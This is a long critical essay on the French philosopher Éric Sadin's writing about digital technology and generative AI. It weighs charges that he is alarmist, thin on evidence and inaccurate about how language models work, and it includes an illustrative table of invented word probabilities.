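# Criticisms of Éric Sadin: alarmism, evidence and political remedies

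## What Sadin argues and how he describes his own writing

Éric Sadin (born in Paris in 1973) is a French writer and philosopher who has published critical books on digital technology since 2009. His central claim is that computer systems, once just tools for handling information, have become authorities that tell people how things stand and what to do, and that people mostly comply. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he has extended the claim to writing, image-making and intellectual work in general. Reviewers and scholars have objected to his tone, evidence and politics, though some of them share much of his diagnosis.

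### The books

Sadin's early books include *Surveillance globale* (2009), about monitoring, and *La Société de l'anticipation* (2011), about prediction. In *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, the Chilean scholar Pizarro Contreras (2021) finds the core of Sadin's thought in the next four books. *L'Humanité augmentée* (Augmented Humanity, 2013) is about handing decisions to software, and *La Vie algorithmique* (Algorithmic Life, 2015) is about collecting data on everything people do and searching it for correlations. *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) is about the worldwide reach of Silicon Valley, and *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (Artificial Intelligence, or the Challenge of the Century, 2018) is about AI as a source of truth.

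In *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* (The Age of the Individual Tyrant, 2020), Sadin turns to the users, whom he describes as disappointed people who, smartphone in hand, trust only their own view of things. *Faire sécession* (2021) is about breaking away from the prevailing order. *La Vie spectrale* (Spectral Life, 2023) covers the metaverse and generative AI, and *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (The Desert of Ourselves, October 2025, with a Spanish translation in 2026) is about what happens to people once machines write and draw for them.

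"Silicolonisation" is Sadin's own word for the worldwide spread of Silicon Valley's economic model and its view of human beings. In Pizarro Contreras's summary, politicians, universities and think tanks bring it in voluntarily by building local "valleys" and start-up incubators. Silicon Valley's view of human beings, which Sadin calls antihumanism, treats human limits and judgement as defects for machines to correct. The media scholar Sutherland (2025), in *Technocritique and its limits*, quotes Sadin's list of the supposed defects: "its cognitive finitude, its beliefs, its hesitations, its doubts". Sadin thinks a person without these would not be free.

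### From storing information to giving orders

Sadin summarized his main argument in a May 2020 interview with Eduardo Febbro of the Argentine daily Página/12, which the Brazilian institute IHU (2020) republished. He says that computers long stored, indexed and manipulated information, but around 2010 they began to work more like expert assessors. They now evaluate situations, often as they unfold, and report things that the people involved had not noticed. His everyday example is Waze, the navigation app that picks the best route. People then take the assessment as the truth, and truth, he says, always has a practical side. Religious dogma calls for obedience, and so does an expert finding that arrives faster than any human could produce it. People act on the finding without slowly weighing things up.

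Sadin calls this authority alētheic power, from the Greek for "unconcealment". In a passage that Sutherland translates, he writes that the results of these analyses have a truth value "insofar as corresponding actions must then be initiated". On this definition, a system has alētheic power whenever people organise their actions around its output, even if the output is wrong. Pizarro Contreras highlights a related idea, which Sadin calls kairos power (*kairos* is Greek for the right moment). In this account, the systems respond at once and correct themselves with every new piece of data, so people have fewer and fewer chances to intervene.

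In the Febbro interview, Sadin distinguishes three degrees of this power. At the inciting level, an app recommends a shop or a route. At the imperative level, software selects job candidates or decides on a loan. For the coercive level, he cites Amazon, where workers follow signals from a system instead of a supervisor.

A hiring case from the 2018 book, retold by Cortes (2020) in the Spanish daily El País, shows the steps together. A woman interviews for a job on her phone through Pymetrics, a recruitment platform. She has to tap the screen when a red dot appears, sing a tune, and recite the alphabet without stumbling. An animated penguin asks the questions, and she never sees or hears a person. Shortly afterwards she gets a notification that she is not suitable for the next round. Sadin grants that the employer has saved time, but asks what happens if she stutters, or answers slowly because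 she thinks before she speaks. The taps and pauses are the stored information, the software interprets them as signs of aptitude, the notification presents the result as the truth about her, and the firm acts on it. Nobody has had to argue for the decision, which worries Sadin more than the loss of jobs does. He told Cortes that work ought to consist of several people reaching a solution from different opinions.

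The same case shows where the argument is loose. The employer treats the score as true, and could have asked a person to review the rejections. The candidate only suffers the result. A driver can ignore Waze with little consequence, whereas an employee who ignores the signals risks the job. "Giving orders" covers all of these relations, although in the candidate's and the employee's cases a company enforces what the machine produces. Sadin partly acknowledges this, since he told Cortes that economic interests define the truth to which the employee bows. But much of what he attributes to a new kind of technology may then be the old power of employers and lenders, exercised faster and with less explanation.

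Sadin rejects the best-known rival description, the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism", because consent is so important in his account. He told Ríos (2022) of the Argentine paper Perfil that surveillance, as he uses the word, serves discipline, which only states pursue. Companies want to guide daily life, generally with people's agreement, he said, and he prefers to speak of a capitalism that administers "our well-being". He added that denouncing only the technology giants lets everyone else off too lightly.

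### The extension to language and creation

Sadin (2026) opens *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Spanish edition of his latest book, with a fable. Nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders, practising, and competing with one another. One morning, some of them announce a device that will produce songs on request. Nearly all the birds immediately stop practising and say they are delighted with the free time, though it never becomes clear how they plan to use it. Sadin compares that morning to 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched and machines began to take over tasks that had until then required human intellect and creativity.

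A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces writing one word or word-piece at a time. Sadin told the French daily Libération (2025) that it picks the word that most often came next in past usage, so it tends to repeat what people have already said. This rough description fits a table of word frequencies better than a present-day model. He finds freedom in human language because people speak by association, each connecting thoughts differently, and nobody knows exactly what they will say a moment from now. He calls the machine's product "thanatologos", a language of death. He also expects companies to profit from it in two ways, through subscriptions to machines that write in people's place and through machines that talk to people, learn which words move them, and steer them towards purchases. He calls this "linguistic capitalism".

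Sadin argues that soon nobody will be able to tell where an image came from, and that a society without shared reference points becomes more violent. He also thinks that the old pattern in which new technology destroys some occupations and creates others has ended, because service work depends on the faculties that the new systems imitate, and displaced workers have no other sector to move into. He believes this will end in what he calls "anhumanity", a condition in which people intervene less and less in the course of events.

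This fits the older argument. In the 2018 version, the machine makes the assessment and the person acts on it, but the person could still, in principle, object. Someone who has stopped putting thoughts into words is less able to do so.

The new book also traces the story back to the Industrial Revolution, when steam-driven machines took over skills that workers had exercised with their own hands and tools, and to the utilitarian habit of judging everything by its benefits. People first put up with the loss in order to survive, and later accepted it in exchange for comfort. Sadin argues that human beings never recover what they give up of themselves, except at the margins, where a few determined individuals or groups hold out. He presents this as a rule that history keeps confirming, which is a large claim to make in a few pages and is hard to reconcile with the guide to action at the end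 of the book. In *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur* (À contretemps, January 2026), Sébastien Navarro, a sympathetic reviewer, likewise remarks that one senses Sadin no longer quite believes in his own list of demands. Navarro also reports a change of view, from a 2018 book that treated AI as a way of ending politics rather than an "anthropological rupture", to a 2025 book in which a redefinition of the human being is already under way. However, "la rupture anthropologique" had already appeared in the subtitle of *La Société de l'anticipation* in 2011.

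### Ellul and technocritique

The title of the 2018 book deliberately echoes *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, which the French thinker Jacques Ellul published in 1954 and which is known in English as *The Technological Society*. Ellul used *la technique* to mean a self-expanding logic of efficiency that comes to govern all of life. The term covers ways of organising people as much as it covers machines. French writers group Ellul and Sadin under *technocritique*, a loose label for varied writing since the eighteenth century that doubts technological progress. The engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy popularised the word in 1975 as the name of a book series.

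Sutherland thinks Sadin takes his basic framework from Ellul, but Pizarro Contreras sees a real break between them. For Ellul, *la technique* is autonomous, independent of economics and politics, whereas Sadin ties it to a human wish to escape effort and uncertainty, and to the capitalism that caters to that wish. Sadin's own comments favour the second reading. He told Kukso (2020), of the Argentine daily La Nación, that technology as a relatively autonomous field has disappeared since Ellul's day, and that economic authorities now dictate its direction. Yet he also writes of a "universal technical principle" imposing itself on everything, which sounds like Ellul. The two ideas do not fit together very well. Different owners or rules might make some of these systems acceptable if the trouble is business, but it is hard to see what would if the trouble is *la technique* itself.

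### The case for the essay

Sadin writes essays in the French sense, which are book-length arguments in a personal voice that do not follow academic research methods. He describes his approach most fully in the introduction to *La Silicolonisation du monde*, which Pizarro Contreras quotes at length. He considers himself in part a whistle-blower author, though not one who reveals hidden wrongdoing. He tries to identify and gather scattered but convergent signs of an imperceptible retreat from democratic gains and of offences against human dignity. He also claims Orwell's title of "political writer" and adds "formalist", by which he means that he cares about precise, clear and elegant language, which he opposes to the digital industry's slogans.

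This offers a serious defence of the essay form. The facts about hiring software, warehouse systems and navigation apps are mostly public, and each has its own specialists, but none of those specialists has the job of asking whether the facts together amount to a single change. An essayist can ask that, and can ask it early. A study measures the effects of a system once people are using it, and by then it may be difficult to remove. Sadin told Ríos that the essential thing needed seeing while action was still possible, and that in many sectors it is now too late. Febbro praises his books for appearing in "real time" and not as a post-mortem. In *L'Humanité augmentée*, Sadin speaks of a phenomenology of contemporary technology (roughly, a close description of how people experience it), which calls for a constant watch on new products and changing habits.

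Sadin's concern with style is part of the same defence. He told Kukso that the terms people use help to form their picture of things, and that politicians who have learned to call AI the inevitable economic horizon have settled the question before any debate. If so, a writer who refuses that vocabulary is already contributing to the defence. Sadin also hopes his writing will have a practical effect on readers, and he offers the 2018 book as a tool with which "to better determine oneself".

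The method has had some successes. *La Société de l'anticipation* came out two years before Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance. In 2018 Sadin predicted that chatbots and virtual assistants would become "almost exclusive interfaces" between people and reality. Sutherland, who is not a follower of Sadin, counts this among the warnings that have held up well.

Still, an ordinary whistle-blower hands over documents that other people can check, and Sadin expressly does without them. He selects the converging signs he relies on, and his method does not require him to look for signs that point the other way. In 2020 he dismissed the promise of automated medical diagnosis because the pandemic had shown a need for beds, space and equipment. Hospitals did need beds, but that does not show whether the diagnoses were any good. He seems aware that the essay needs outside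 support, since he also told Kukso that critics must answer the industry with testimony from workplaces, schools, hospitals and courts, and he invited such witnesses to the "counter-summit" on AI that he organised in Paris in February 2025.

Sadin is not known to have replied directly to any named reviewer, but he has answered criticism in general terms. He says he came to the internet in 1998 with the same enthusiasm as everyone else, which counters the idea that he was always an enemy of the digital world. In 2020 he told Cortes that he did not deny that humans and machines could complement each other, but added, "let's talk in five years". He answers those who would leave the subject to experts by saying that most self-appointed experts have interests of their own. He also criticises allies who speak of "technofascism", a notion he called simplistic in Libération because it leaves out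 the politicians, employers and billions of contented users who keep the system going.

### His readers

Sadin reaches his French readers mainly through the press and general bookshops. An IHU profile (2017) lists Le Monde, Libération and Les Inrockuptibles among the papers he regularly writes for, along with Die Zeit in Germany. A 2022 study by Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow, cited by Sutherland, found that the French news media quoted him more often than any other critic of Silicon Valley. His publisher L'échappée, in its announcement of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), puts sales of three of his titles at more than 15,000 copies.

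Sadin has an unusually large following in Latin America for an author of this kind. Carmona (2022) wrote in the Argentine cultural weekly Revista Ñ that he "fills auditoriums" and has become an everyday reference there on what technology does to the idea of the human. The Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra has published most of his main books in Spanish, and academics in Argentina and Chile review and discuss them. English-language scholars have mostly ignored him. Sutherland knows of only one earlier substantive treatment, in Mark Hansen's *Feed-Forward* (2015), which discusses Sadin's 2011 book.

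Libération introduced its 2025 interview with Sadin by saying that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as a whistle-blower with second sight. His critics mainly object that he is hostile to technology as such, that his apocalyptic tone exaggerates the danger, that he offers little evidence or technical detail, and that his political remedies are vague.

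## Whether Sadin is hostile to technology itself, and whether his alarm is excessive

Critics of Sadin tend to conflate two complaints, that he hates technology and that he exaggerates its dangers. These need different evidence, because a writer's attitude to machines doesn't settle whether he describes their dangers accurately. Sadin himself makes the complaints easy to confuse. *Éric Sadin* (Fernández Irusta, 2026), published in La Nación when he visited Buenos Aires in November 2026, quotes him as saying that God, if he exists, should punish people by making smartphones disappear for 24 hours. The joke is aimed at an ordinary object rather than a company, and it presents the matter as one of sin and punishment.

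### The argument from autonomy

Sutherland makes the most careful case that Sadin rejects technology as such, drawing on four books Sadin published between 2013 and 2018. He argues that Sadin judges digital systems against an idea of human nature, in which people have independent judgement, free choice and an inexhaustible capacity to create, and therefore a "natural right to use our subjectivity". Sadin thinks this holds in every culture and period. He also writes of a tradition of "the mastery and full lucidity of human action", which he says automated systems now threaten.

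Sutherland objects that nobody has ever lived like this. People learn to judge and create through schooling, writing, instruments and other people's methods, and he thinks Sadin leaves out whatever "comes in-between" people and their use of these powers. Printed books are technical products too, yet Sadin recommends his own 2018 book partly for the "exquisite sensation of touching printed pages".

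If full autonomy has never existed, then any technology, institution or policy can count as an obstacle to it, including a school timetable or a hiring algorithm. According to Sutherland, it then hardly matters what a particular system does well or badly, since each is just another example of human captivity. Sadin also loses his grounds for calling the present unprecedented, because by this measure people have always been captive. Sutherland concludes that Sadin ends up in an asceticism "utterly hostile to *la technique* in all its forms", in which people must keep purifying themselves of technical influences but can never succeed. He points out that Ellul was more cautious and admitted that we do not understand very well what a human being is.

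The weak point in Sutherland's argument is the inference that, because nobody reaches the ideal, everything counts against it equally. Nobody is perfectly healthy, yet doctors can still rank a cancer as worse than a cold. Sutherland's conclusion follows only if Sadin cannot rank the obstacles, which is not quite true. The scale of inciting, imperative and coercive power that Sadin gave Febbro in 2020 ranks systems by what they do to people. However, it measures only what a system takes away, not what people gain, so a program that recommends a cancer screening would rank the same as one that recommends shoes.

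### Sadin's possible replies

Sadin once made much the same criticism. In *Surveillance globale* (2009), he mocked the "naivety" of thinkers such as Plato, Rousseau, Heidegger and Guy Debord, who argue that we must recover the unchanging core of a "human" that should have stayed safe from history. In fairness to Sadin, Sutherland reports the passage in a footnote, but adds that Sadin's later books make the same argument.

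The introduction to *El desierto de nosotros mismos* mostly supports Sutherland here. Sadin writes that the nightingales' gift is "not at all innate", since they learn it from their elders, which is close to what Sutherland wants him to admit. But by the end of the introduction he defends people's "innate gifts" against rhythms of life he calls unnatural. He also describes workers before the steam engine as almost at one with their tools, in small communities whose members depended on one another, and he admires William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist who championed handicraft.

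Even Navarro, who likes the book, remarks in À contretemps that Sadin sometimes idealises a "humanist" past. Navarro writes that the old chalk-and-blackboard schoolroom was also a place of barracks discipline, and that some teachers of the French Third Republic handed out rulers as pretend rifles to instil patriotism. In an admiring introduction to a May 2020 interview published by IHU Unisinos (2020), the writer denied that Sadin mourns a lost age. That is harder to maintain after the 2025 book, and the 2009 passage is no longer an adequate defence.

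A better reply is that Sadin attacks an industry and its doctrine. Sutherland himself says that Sadin's main enemy is the antihumanism of the big technology companies. In *Sadin, E. La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, a review in the Chilean journal Universum, Andrada-Zurita (2023) explains that Sadin denies that technology is neutral, because these systems exist to steer human action and are backed by political and economic interests. On that view, a system built for other purposes might be acceptable.

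Since then, Sadin has widened his criticism to include users. In Libération he called it childish to point only at tech's "big bad wolves". He goes further in his new account of the internet, writing that from the beginning it kept bodies fixed in front of screens, just as television had. He rejects the familiar story that free networks promised emancipation until private companies took them over. Given his own enthusiasm in 1998, this is a judgement in hindsight. If he is right, replacing the companies would not fix the internet.

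The same difficulty arises with generative AI. In *Eric Sadin*, an interview for El País, Verdú (2026) suggested that Sadin wanted a ban, and Sadin answered that it should have come "from the beginning". Friera (2026), in *Éric Sadin*, reported for Página/12 on a Buenos Aires lecture in which Sadin regretted that nobody had banned it from schools, because he believes children are becoming people who cannot write or speak in their own name. He also told that audience that using ChatGPT contradicts being an anticapitalist, which does suggest that he objects to the industry. However, he dislikes a language model's prose because of how the machine produces it, and a model run by a public library would produce it in the same way.

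None of these interviewers seems to have asked Sadin outright whether he is a technophobe. Jorge Fontevecchia came closest, in Perfil's *Éric Sadin* (2026), when he asked why handing over our intellectual and creative faculties should differ in kind from earlier handovers. Sadin answered that until about the 1950s much technology worked as a prosthesis. People invented tools and machines to move faster or lift more than the body can, and he said none of that meant "a negation of what we are". He said the Industrial Revolution had tended to turn workers into robots who kept the machines running, but that many of its devices had also widened people's capacity to act on the world and brought benefits.

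Of Sadin's replies, this one fits his later books best. It gives him a reason to treat a crane and a chatbot differently, which he could not do if he were hostile to every tool. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 introduction, where he calls the Industrial Revolution "the first era of the dispossession of the masses" and presents better housing, more purchasing power, paid holidays and public services as what people received for consenting to the "amputation" of their capacities. Besonías (2026), in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, complains that Sadin forgets the gains in medicine, sanitation and food, without which a philosopher from a working-class family might be spending twelve hours a day down a mine. Besonías is a teacher writing in his own newsletter, partway through the book, and his opinion carries little weight beside the academic reviews, but he is largely right about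 the introduction.

The line between extending a person and replacing one is also hard to draw. A newcomer to France who has a chatbot draft a letter to her landlord can now do something she could not do before, so the machine is a prosthesis by one of Sadin's tests. But she has also handed over the work of putting her thoughts into words, so it has taken over a faculty by his other test. Sadin would need a rule for deciding which matters more, and it would probably have to depend on the person. Sadin's case for a ban is much stronger for a schoolchild who is supposed to be learning to write.

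Reviewers of the 2018 book had already noticed that he weighs technology's benefits and harms unevenly. Andrada-Zurita says that Sadin acknowledges the advantages and conveniences of new technologies but leans towards the negative side. She asks what he makes of the online and hybrid teaching that universities kept after the pandemic, and whether he will go on resisting every advantage "inflexibly". The Argentine reviewer of *Éric Sadin, La inteligencia Artificial o el desafío del siglo* likewise found "enormous scepticism" in the book towards the promised harmony between people and machines. So Sadin objects to delegating judgement and language to machines rather than to technology itself. He has grown firmer about this with each book, and he rarely considers what people gain from it.

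### A catastrophe without killer machines

Sadin's prediction is in one respect milder than his tone suggests. He expects people to hand over their intellectual and creative work because it is easier, and gradually become less capable. He told Verdú that the fear of a superior intelligence terrorising humanity, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, was adolescent thinking. But when Verdú asked whether the apocalypse had begun on 30 November 2022, Sadin did not object to the word, and replied that he could not understand how nobody else saw the "civilizational catastrophe" that was coming.

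Sadin has a reason for raising the alarm early. If people lose the habit of forming their own judgements, they will also be worse at judging what they have lost, so waiting for proof carries a risk that it would not carry with a faulty car. He told Fontevecchia that the arrival of generative AI had called for *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, but that everyone had rushed at the machines instead. He glosses the word as prudence and careful judgement in delicate situations, and Kukso also describes him as trying to restore prudence to thinking about technology. But prudence in this sense would also mean weighing the drawbacks of a ban, and he says much less about those.

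Sutherland, Sadin's sharpest critic on technology, largely defends him against the charge of alarmism. He mentions Grégory Chatonsky and Yves Citton, who wrote in 2024 that generative AI offers pleasures that "technocritical pastors" will never understand, but makes clear that he does not share this position. He thinks present conditions have largely borne out Sadin's pessimism, although he disagrees with some of the specific diagnoses. He also finds Sadin more down to earth than Jean Baudrillard or Paul Virilio, earlier French theorists whose writing on media and technology was far more speculative. Sutherland's defence is mostly an overall impression, and it better supports Sadin's pessimism in general than his claims about how large the dangers are.

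### One rupture after another

Sutherland disagrees with Sadin about the scale. Sadin's books use phrases such as "for the first time in history" and "never before in history" so often, and about such different things, that Sutherland can no longer tell what is supposed to be special about the present. The books also keep adding origins and tipping points.

Sadin has repeatedly described the present as a historic turning point. In 2011 he saw an "anthropological rupture" in a web that anticipates what people will do. In 2013 he wrote that we "probably do not fully grasp" how exceptional our time is. D'Addario (2020) quotes the claim in his next AI book that Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist who saw the end of history in the triumph of liberalism after 1989, was mistaken, and that the end is arriving now with the general use of AI. According to Ouellet, the thesis of Sadin's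 2020 and 2021 books is that the pandemic consolidated a "civilisational rupture" and a mutation of the human being. In a 2023 lecture reported by IHU Unisinos (2023), Sadin called the spread of AI a "civilisational movement". In his 2025 book, he wrote that the launch of ChatGPT crossed "an unprecedented threshold in the history of humanity".

Sadin could say that he has been describing stages of one long process as it speeds up, and the 2025 introduction partly reads that way. But there he also writes that the digital "innovations" of earlier years did not really break with anything and only consolidated a dispossession two centuries old, which would mean that there was no rupture in 2011. He may still be right about generative AI, since a system that writes on request does differ from one that predicts purchases. But he has announced so many breaks that his announcing another is no longer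 much reason to believe in it.

### Pretentious or vivid

Opinions of Sadin's prose differ a good deal, and they do not line up with opinions of his alarm. Ouellet (2023), in *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin*, calls it "prétentieuse et ampoulée" (pretentious and bombastic), says that it becomes really tiring, and recommends a book by somebody else. Yet Ouellet, who teaches at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says one can only agree with Sadin's diagnosis of the tyrannical individual. He warns of "technological barbarism" himself, so he can hardly be objecting to gloom. (His objections to Sadin's politics are a separate matter.)

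Navarro enjoys the style that wears Ouellet out, and finds panache in coinages such as "gouvernementalité grammatico-artificielle", roughly government through artificial grammar. Arroyo (2025), in *Éric Sadin and Artificial Intelligence as the greatest challenge of contemporaneity*, praises the philosophical depth of the 2018 book. Sutherland commends Sadin's concern for clear and elegant language, but thinks the clarity often draws attention to how limited the claims are.

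Andrada-Zurita found the 2018 book attractive at first but at times "a bit apocalyptic and intense", because Sadin insists so strongly that AI leads *inevitably* to a radical antihumanism. Besonías similarly calls the new book's view of AI Manichaean, meaning that it divides the world into good and evil, and he mocks its millenarianism, the expectation that the present order is about to end. In a small but fair example, he objects to Sadin calling AI a "crude" copy of the brain's operations. He would have preferred Sadin to say that AI lacks consciousness and empathy, which is a claim people can discuss. He also thinks that believing an outcome is inevitable paralyses the will.

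### The deadline

Sadin used to be more hopeful. In 2018 he wrote that every movement that scorns human freedom had eventually met resistance as it grew. In the 2025 introduction, he wrote that what people give up of themselves is almost always gone for good. Yet that October he told Libération that people still had "two or three years" to insist on a say in their own affairs, after which the automation of the world would have consolidated and it would be "définitivement trop tard" (definitively too late).

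These statements can just about be reconciled if people cannot recover the faculties they have lost but can still stop losing more. The deadline is harder to defend. Sadin did not say how anyone could recognise that automation had "consolidated", and he had already told Ríos in 2022 that it was too late in many sectors. The context suggests that he meant the deadline as a call to action. He had just said that his 2025 counter-summit drew a crowd but that the energy then fell away like a soufflé, which was why he had ended the book with a practical guide.

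A short deadline may get people to act, but it also gives them a date after which they can stop trying. This one runs out between October 2027 and October 2028, and more than a year of it has already passed. In his interview with Verdú a year later, Sadin said instead that the longer we wait, the more serious it will become. That warning is easier to defend, and it would still give people a reason to act in 2029.

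## Whether his claims about AI rest on evidence

### Anecdotes and proof

Thibault Le Texier made one of the earliest and bluntest complaints about Sadin's evidence in a review for the journal Quaderni in 2014–2015. Le Texier is a French researcher who later used archives to discredit the Stanford prison experiment, a 1971 psychology study. Sutherland quotes him as finding Sadin "more declamatory than argumentative" and his work closer to "a science-fiction essay made from essentially non-scientific materials" than to a rigorous analysis of things people can observe. The review came out before Sadin's books on Silicon Valley and AI, but others have made similar criticisms of those books.

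Óscar Díaz Rodríguez (2020), in *Sadin, Éric, La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, recommends the 2018 book to anyone interested in the philosophy of AI. But he finds its bibliography thin and often journalistic, with too much about France and too little argument with the field's leading authors. Arroyo admires the book's learning, including its use of Kant, Hobbes, Nietzsche and Hannah Arendt. Both can be right, because Sadin's wide reading in philosophy is not evidence about how AI performs, such as whether a hiring program picks good staff.

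In 1993, long before Sadin's first critical book, the French communication scholar Daniel Bougnoux complained about writers who lump unlike phenomena together and turn them "into a Satan or scapegoat" without looking at how people use them. Sutherland, who cites him, thinks such complaints usually reflect academic posturing more than any real flaw in an author. That seems too generous in Sadin's case, because his central claim, that people mostly obey these systems, is about use. A driver who ignores Waze because she knows a better road is evidence against him, and someone would have to study many drivers to find out how common this is.

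Sutherland describes Sadin's books as "grounded in concrete historical, political, and technological contexts", and Libération introduced the 2025 book as "documenté" (well researched). But Sutherland also says that Sadin treats history as a "storehouse of quotations and anecdotes", and Sadin's contemporary cases are also anecdotal. The Pymetrics interview shows that a company can reject a candidate this way, but not how many companies do or whether a human interviewer would have treated her better. As evidence of chaos in schools, Sadin told Libération only that "echoes" of it were reaching us.

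Navarro's review in À contretemps describes a case in closer detail. A man who looks after the green spaces in Navarro's village was happily planning the information panels for a future arboretum until his superior told him to stop because AI would do the job faster and much better. The example comes from only one village, but readers can see who made the decision and what the man lost.

As an essayist giving an early warning, Sadin can fairly do without survey data, but he needs a correct description of computers because he draws conclusions about human freedom from it. The French sociologist Dominique Boullier makes a distinction that helps to show why. In a passage of *Critique du numérique, numérisation de la critique* that is not about Sadin, he describes the essay as a genre especially prized in France, which interprets everything digital from one radical angle. He refuses to rank this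 kind of criticism below academic work, but he distinguishes critics who apply an existing theory, such as Marxism, from those who develop concepts specifically for digital technology, and he expects the latter to fit their analysis closely to how it works. Sadin belongs to the second group, since alētheic power is a concept about what computers do.

### Repeating the industry's boasts

Sutherland finds it "remarkable" that Sadin, who has such contempt for the technology companies' rhetoric, so willingly believes their engineers' and entrepreneurs' boasts. When Sadin writes that digital systems aspire to "faultless management of almost all sectors of society", he is repeating a sales pitch as a warning. Lee Vinsel, an American historian of technology, named this habit "criti-hype" in 2021. The critic's warning depends on the product working as advertised, because there is much less to fear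 if it doesn't.

Sutherland also disputes Sadin's 2018 description of an "implacable alliance" of industry, politicians and academics. Sutherland thinks that the companies compete with one another and want profits and monopolies, and that much of the present situation is due to chance.

Sadin has since given a better account of the alliance. The members of the coalition he described in Libération, from the technology companies to their contented users, each pursue their own interests, so his account doesn't require a common plan.

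The charge that Sadin overrates AI has weakened for a different reason, which is that AI has improved greatly. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2018 a reader could reasonably dismiss claims that computers outperformed human experts as marketing, but in several fields that is no longer reasonable. Still, a system can be excellent at programming and poor at predicting who will make a good employee. Sadin tends to treat all these systems as one power, so he rarely has to say which claims about their abilities he believes.

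### How a language model picks a word

In 2025 Sadin made the opposite mistake. He described AI as choosing the word that has most often followed the last one, and so mostly repeating the past. Some programs do work this way. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, composed sentences from the frequencies of word pairs. The sentences make sense for only a few words at a time.

Sadin's rule depends on P(next word | last word), the probability of each possible next word given only the one before it, whereas a language model computes P(next word | all the text so far), up to some maximum length. The model can't look these probabilities up in a record of past usage, because people have written only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of just ten words. So the model estimates the probabilities from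 patterns that training has left in its billions of numerical parameters. The program then usually draws a word at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

After the model has learned to predict text, developers train it further. They have it answer many questions, score the answers with human ratings or automatic checks, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this might work for the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is".

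| Next word | Sadin's rule (last word only) | Model using the whole sentence | Same model after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sydney | almost 0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Canberra | almost 0 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| all other words together | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If "a" is the word that most often follows "is", Sadin's rule picks "a" whatever the sentence is about. A model that uses the whole sentence mostly gets Australia's capital, Canberra, right. But many people wrongly think the capital is Sydney, and drawing at random from the model's probabilities would produce that mistake about 22 times in 100. Suppose the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for any other. The average reward is the probability of "Canberra", which training raises from 0.70 to 0.96, so the probabilities no longer reflect how often people have written each word.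 OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT with human ratings before releasing it, so Sadin's description did not fit even the product whose launch he considers decisive.

Random drawing also gives a model a way to depart from the past. If it tries a certain line of proof once in a thousand attempts, it will try it about ten times in ten thousand. If a checker confirms that the proof works, further training can make the model use that approach often, even if it was rare in the texts the model learned from.

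The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI merely reproduces existing work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The AI systems could not have copied solutions that nobody had found. Counterexamples, which one might expect a fast machine to be good at finding, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

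Some of the work is also elegant. The mathematician Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, described GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems as a proof from "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God keeping the most beautiful proofs.

Sadin qualified his claim by saying that the machines do *more* reproducing than generating of "full novelty", and he could argue that these proofs recombine known techniques. But most human proofs do that too, and nobody calls them reproductions. Alejandro Ramírez Figueroa of the University of Chile had written in his review *Éric Sadin, La inteligencia Artificial o el desafío del siglo* that Sadin doesn't directly ask who produces scientific knowledge, although digital systems might have their greatest power there. Mathematics now looks like an example of that power, which is hard to explain if AI is an echo of past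 usage.

Sadin's contrast with unpredictable human speech has a similar problem, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will write either when the program draws its words at random. His better argument doesn't depend on the statistics and would hold however much the models improved. If a person lets a machine write a condolence letter, the letter may be fresh and well phrased, but the sender still hasn't worked out what to say to the bereaved.

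### Uniform prose

Sadin also fears a "lugubre uniformisation du monde" (a dismal sameness spreading over the world), and some experimental evidence supports this fear. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found the resulting stories more creative on average, but the stories resembled one another more than those by writers without this help.

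Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, asked people to write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The passages people wrote themselves were as varied with InstructGPT as without it, so the similarity came mainly from the model's text.

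These were early models, but Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that many newer ones, including models from different companies, also gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

So Sadin is probably right about the sameness, but wrong about at least part of its cause. He blames the prediction of likely words, but in the essay experiment the model trained only to predict words did no measurable harm. The narrowing appeared with the model shaped by people's ratings. The difference matters because developers can change what they reward, and could reward variety. The experiments did not test his larger fear, that people will lose the ability to write. They measured what people wrote with help, and testing that fear would mean taking the help away after a few years and seeing how well people wrote without it.

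### Three forecasts

Sadin rarely attaches dates or numbers to his predictions, which makes them hard to score. In 2018 he forecast that assistants would become "almost exclusive interfaces" with reality. He was right about the direction, and he deserves credit for seeing early how important assistants would become. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a search engine or a friend. But the prediction as he worded it has not come true. Most of those people still look at websites, watch the news and talk to their colleagues, and a large part of humanity doesn't use a chatbot at all.

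His forecast about office work is harder to judge. In October 2025 he told Libération that people were already talking of a "jobs apocalypse" among white-collar workers, with job losses in the hundreds of thousands.

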